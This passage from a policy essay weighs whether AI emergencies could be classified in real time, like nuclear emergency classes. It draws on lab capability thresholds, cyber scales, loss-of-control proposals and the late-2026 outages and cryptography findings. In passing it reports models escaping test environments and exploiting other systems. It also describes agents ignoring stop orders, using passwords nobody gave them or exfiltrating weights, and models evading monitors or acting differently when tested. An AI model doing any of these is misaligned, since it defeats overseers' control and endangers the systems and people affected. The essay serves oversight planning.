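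TC260 issued practical guidance, which creates no legal duty to declare anything. The ranking also mixes urgency with severity. It depends partly on how important the affected service and data are, which a company can know at once, and partly on how serious the business losses are, which may take weeks to add up. If thieves copied a dangerous model without interrupting the service, the company might have no business losses in the first hour.

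China's general emergency law ranks warnings of natural disasters and accidents by urgency, likely development and possible harm, and grades the events themselves separately. AI incidents do not yet have an equivalent system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that Chinese authorities now regard AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics, but that the mechanisms for preparing for them remain underdeveloped.

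### Capability thresholds grade models

AI companies' safety frameworks contain levels, some of which sound like alarm levels. Each company promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The table describes the versions that three companies published in 2025.

| Developer | Levels | What reaching a level requires |
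|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels, numbered upwards | Stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | For High, safeguards before release; for Critical, safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier "alert thresholds" in testing | A plan for security and for limits on how people can use the model |

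A model might break out of its test environment and start exploiting weaknesses in other companies' systems. Newsroom America reports dozens of recent incidents of this kind. The escape doesn't change the model's capability level, so the staff on shift can't use that level to decide whether to cut the network connection or whom to call.

Nuclear hazard categories are closer to these thresholds than emergency classes are. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, notes that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. It recommends that government agencies set similar hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies would no longer choose the levels, but the levels would still describe how dangerous a model could be, whether or not anything had gone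 wrong.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reaches a similar result by comparing developers' frameworks with the four phases of China's emergency system. It finds that the frameworks' core structure matches the prevention and monitoring phases. Emergency classes are used in the other two phases, response and recovery.

As with emergency classes, a company can act on the thresholds before it is certain they have been crossed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out and thought it better to act early.

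Capability levels could also help staff classify an emergency while it is under way. At a nuclear plant, the same power failure leads to different classes depending on whether the reactor is hot or cold. Similarly, the theft of a model that can help people make weapons should lead to a higher class than the theft of one that can't. Staff would already know the model's level before the theft.

### Cyber incident scales

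Governments already grade some computer emergencies while they are happening. The US cyber incident severity schema dates from 2016, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) introduced its current categories in 2018.

| | US severity schema | British incident categories |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Level 0 to Level 5, the worst | Category 6 to Category 1, the worst |
| Worst level | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, to the stability of government or to lives | An attack that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths |
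| Who assigns it | Federal agencies | The NCSC |
| What follows | From Level 3, agencies can form a joint group to coordinate the response | Ministers lead the response to a Category 1 attack; the NCSC or the police lead most others |

These cyberattack schemes work more like nuclear emergency classes than the AI schemes do, because officials assign levels during an event and the level helps determine who responds. But neither has an equivalent of the 15-minute rule or a list of readings that make a level compulsory. The actions tied to each level mostly concern who will be in charge. People near a reactor receive instructions in a General Emergency, but a hospital would still have to ask what a Category 1 attack meant for its own computers.

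Both schemes also mix urgency with severity. The top American level covers an imminent threat, so officials can assign it before any damage occurs, while the top British category requires disruption or other serious effects. The middle American levels depend on how likely harm is and how large it would be. On that basis, a completed theft of government secrets could rank above a computer worm that had reached only a few machines but was doubling its reach every ten minutes. The worm would need a faster response, even though the theft had been more serious so far.

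An AI event may also fall outside the British categories, which describe cyberattacks. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes a customer's records has not carried out an attack. *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation by Kumakaw, a manager at Google, distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, from AI incidents, which concern the output and logic of a model. The slides also mention a "P0 incident", a common engineering label for the highest priority. Companies therefore sort AI incidents by urgency internally, but these labels place no duty on anyone outside the company.

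### Proposals for loss of control

Most proposals for AI emergencies concern loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by the research organisation RAND, examines how people would detect, escalate and contain such an incident. RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

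Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish degrees of loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels instead. The framework by Gomez and colleagues, which sorts incidents for an international response, also covers loss of control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of threat.

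| Proposal | Levels | What determines the level | Actions attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | None | Thresholds still missing | None by level |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control | How severe the consequences are and how long they persist | None by level; limits in advance on where AI systems run and what they may do |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Five, starting at 0 | Observed signs of loss of control | An intervention by policymakers, matched to the risk |
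| Gomez and colleagues | Discard, alert, escalate | Some dangerous events at once; otherwise harm and spread | An international response |
| Wasil and colleagues | None | Three scenarios: an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals its weights, or users get help with biological weapons | Plans the government should write for each |

The degrees used by Stix and colleagues are closer to INES than to emergency classes, because an important part of severity is persistence, which takes time to observe. An engineer who has just lost contact with an agent cannot know whether the loss will last ten minutes or be permanent.

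The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* mixes the two tasks more openly. It calls its levels "severity levels" but proposes that policymakers use them to decide when to pause and intervene. Level 0 means normal operation, with no signs of loss of control in research, testing or real use. After dozens of escapes from test environments, the world is no longer at Level 0. The scale therefore seems better suited to tracking how worried governments should be in general than to managing a single escape.

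The framework by Gomez and colleagues has the most useful trigger, because a few dangerous events, such as the theft of model weights, lead to immediate escalation. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary of the framework, gives two reasons for this: there is little time to intervene, and no single organisation sees the whole path to harm.

However, the framework's first step is to establish whether AI was a causal factor. This is easy when model weights are stolen, but it works badly for a power cut or a failing air traffic network, because responders may need to act hours or days before they know.

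### The outages of November 2026

The week of 11 to 17 November was a good test of how much anyone can classify early. Microsoft's e-mail and office services failed worldwide on 11 November, the US air traffic network failed on the 13th, and JPMorgan Chase's online banking failed on the 16th. Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), published in The Week, reported panic buying.

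The air traffic failure had the most immediate consequences. At about 3:36 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, control centres saw unstable radar and communications data, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026). By about 4 p.m. the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had stopped all departures nationwide. The more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

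Three days before the outage, the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART to all 22 centres that handle cross-country flights. America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), a newsletter's running record of the event, noted that people on cable news and social media were blaming the tool within an hour.

The table separates what officials could tell in the first hour from what they learned later.

| Question | In the first hour | Later |
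|---|---|---|
| What is failing? | Radar and communications data are unreliable | Staff trace the fault to network equipment overloaded with connection attempts |
| How far has it spread? | Several centres, and it is spreading fast | 17 of the 22 centres |
| Do staff still control the system? | Partly: radar and communications still work but staff can't rely on them | Control returns after staff isolate the source; departures resume at about 8:15 p.m. |
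| Is it an attack? | No sign of one, but officials can't rule it out | The next day, officials conclude that it was not |
| Did the AI tool contribute? | No evidence that it did | By about 10 p.m., officials blame ageing equipment instead |
| What started it? | Unknown | Maintenance by a contractor, L3Harris, though not yet whether the router or its installer was at fault |
| Is it linked to the other outages? | Unknown | Officials find no common cause |

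Answers to the first three questions were enough to make the most important decision, which was to ground flights. Ma (2026), in *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*, reports that the FAA did so because the fault had disrupted some radar feeds. Sending up more aircraft would have been unsafe whether the cause was an attack, a broken router or a faulty AI tool. The problem also spread so fast that the White House Situation Room and the FBI became involved before anyone knew the cause.

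The FAA would have been wrong to wait for answers to the last four questions, although they mattered for rating severity and preventing another failure. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explained the next day that routers had received more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. By then, thousands of passengers had missed their flights. *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that the FAA's preliminary findings point to facilities in Texas and Arkansas as the possible source. *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports about 12,462 cancelled flights.

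If the FAA had needed a special class for AI emergencies, it could not have declared one that afternoon if the class required proof of AI involvement. If suspicion had been enough, the FAA would have declared an AI emergency in which AI apparently had no part, and many people would have remembered the announcement better than the correction.

It would have made more sense to base the emergency class on the effects and treat AI as a possible cause that justified some extra steps. The FAA describes SMART as a planning tool whose suggestions humans review, so switching it off for an evening and saving its records would probably have caused little disruption. Staff could have done both without deciding whether SMART had caused the problem.

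Even the final answer about AI's role was ambiguous. The government found no evidence that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. But Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes an indirect connection in which AI tools are finding so many security flaws that organisations are rushing to patch them, and hurried patches can break systems. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. Whether that makes it an AI incident depends on the definition, which should be settled before an outage begins.

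### A warning with no harm to rate

Three weeks later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers were testing unreleased models when they found the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

The companies acted before anyone had reported harm. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They also sped up moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that the weaknesses don't affect, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

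There was little for a retrospective rating to assess, since no system had failed and no data was known to be stolen. The nearest nuclear parallel is Davis-Besse, which the NRC rated Level 3 for weakened defences although the plant apparently declared no emergency. If AI had such a scale, the companies' discovery might also get a fairly high rating for weakened defences, even though nobody needed to act within 15 minutes.

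The government's warnings on 2 December show how easily people confuse urgency with imminent harm. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three federal bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", which Reuters could not at first reconcile with the three bodies' statement.

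The messages are compatible because replacing encryption takes years, so an organisation may have to start now to avoid harm much later. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the replacement, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Adversaries may also be collecting encrypted data now to read once they can. In that case, some of the harm could already be under way without anyone being able to measure it.

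Many readers didn't get that explanation. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. An agreed class could have made this clearer by stating who had to act and by when. For example, it could have specified that operators of classified networks should start replacing equipment immediately and that the public didn't need to do anything. Residents near a nuclear plant likewise know that an Unusual Event requires no action from them.

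But it is hard to see what preset condition would trigger such a class. Nuclear staff can check a water level against a list, but here the evidence was a mathematical result that the companies and the government were keeping secret, for good reason, so outsiders had to trust their judgement. The companies also had to allow for the possibility that other laboratories might find the same weaknesses, and no instrument can detect when that happens.

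### Would live classes be worth the trouble?

False alarms are the most obvious objection. Suppose a large AI company sees 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which five are real emergencies. A monitoring system that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would raise about 54 alarms, 50 of them false.

That is a bad record if each alarm shuts down a service that hospitals use, but it is acceptable if an engineer responds by checking the system, saving the records and suspending one agent's access. The NRC accepted frequent declarations at the lowest classes for the same reason. The objection is therefore much stronger for the top class than for the bottom one, and the top class could require more evidence, as a General Emergency does.

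A harder problem is that the indicators are weak. Engineers know how a reactor behaves when it loses cooling, but RAND warns that AI models may behave differently in tests than in real use, and that people can run and modify openly available models where nobody is monitoring them. A model's written reasoning can also become less informative, as it did after the training error Google described in its 2026 account of Gemini 4 Argon.

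Staff can observe some conditions without knowing what a model is trying to do. An agent may keep working after its operator has told it to stop, use a password nobody gave it, or connect to a computer outside its test environment. A large file of model weights may leave the company's network. These conditions resemble emergency action levels (EALs) much more closely than a judgement that a model has become deceptive does. A scheme built on them would catch the clumsier incidents first and miss an AI system that was careful enough to avoid them.

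Political pressure could push a declaration in either direction. During the November outages, President Trump told people to "relax". When Governor Newsom released California's plan, he accused the federal government of reckless failure. A government may want a high class because it unlocks emergency powers, while a company may want to avoid one because customers and investors will hear of it.

Preset conditions would help with both kinds of pressure, since an inspector could check afterwards whether staff had seen the condition and declared the class. They would not remove that pressure, because people would argue about the conditions when writing them. NEI has changed several nuclear EALs over the years, usually for good technical reasons, and AI companies would also have many reasons to change their conditions. Keeping the class separate from any severity rating would also help, because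 staff could then declare an emergency without admitting that something terrible had happened.

The lack of agreed actions is the most serious objection. Declaring a General Emergency is useful because the authorities already have a plan for sheltering or evacuating people. If an AI company declared the equivalent today, most of the people notified would not know whether to disconnect an agent, change passwords, go back to paper records or wait.

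Shutting down a model can also do harm, because customers may have built it into their payment systems or medical services. An evacuation carries a similar risk, since it may move patients who would be safer staying where they are. The Bureau of AI therefore advises companies to record how they would disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would stop working, and then to practise the procedure. It also notes that widely used standards for managing AI risk support setting thresholds but do not define an emergency trigger.

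A shutdown also has to come early enough. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. If a company waits until it has enough evidence to be sure, switching off its own copy might not be enough. This is the strongest argument for classifying an AI emergency while it is under way, and the nuclear industry accepted the same argument for declaring a General Emergency while a reactor's containment is still intact.

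For many AI failures, existing emergency systems may be good enough. The FAA could stop departures without an AI class, and having one would not have helped the passengers grounded on 13 November. A hospital can likewise switch to paper records whatever broke its computers. A separate class helps when AI's involvement changes the response, for instance when other customers are running the same model and should suspend it too. Those customers would have no other reliable way to find out in time.
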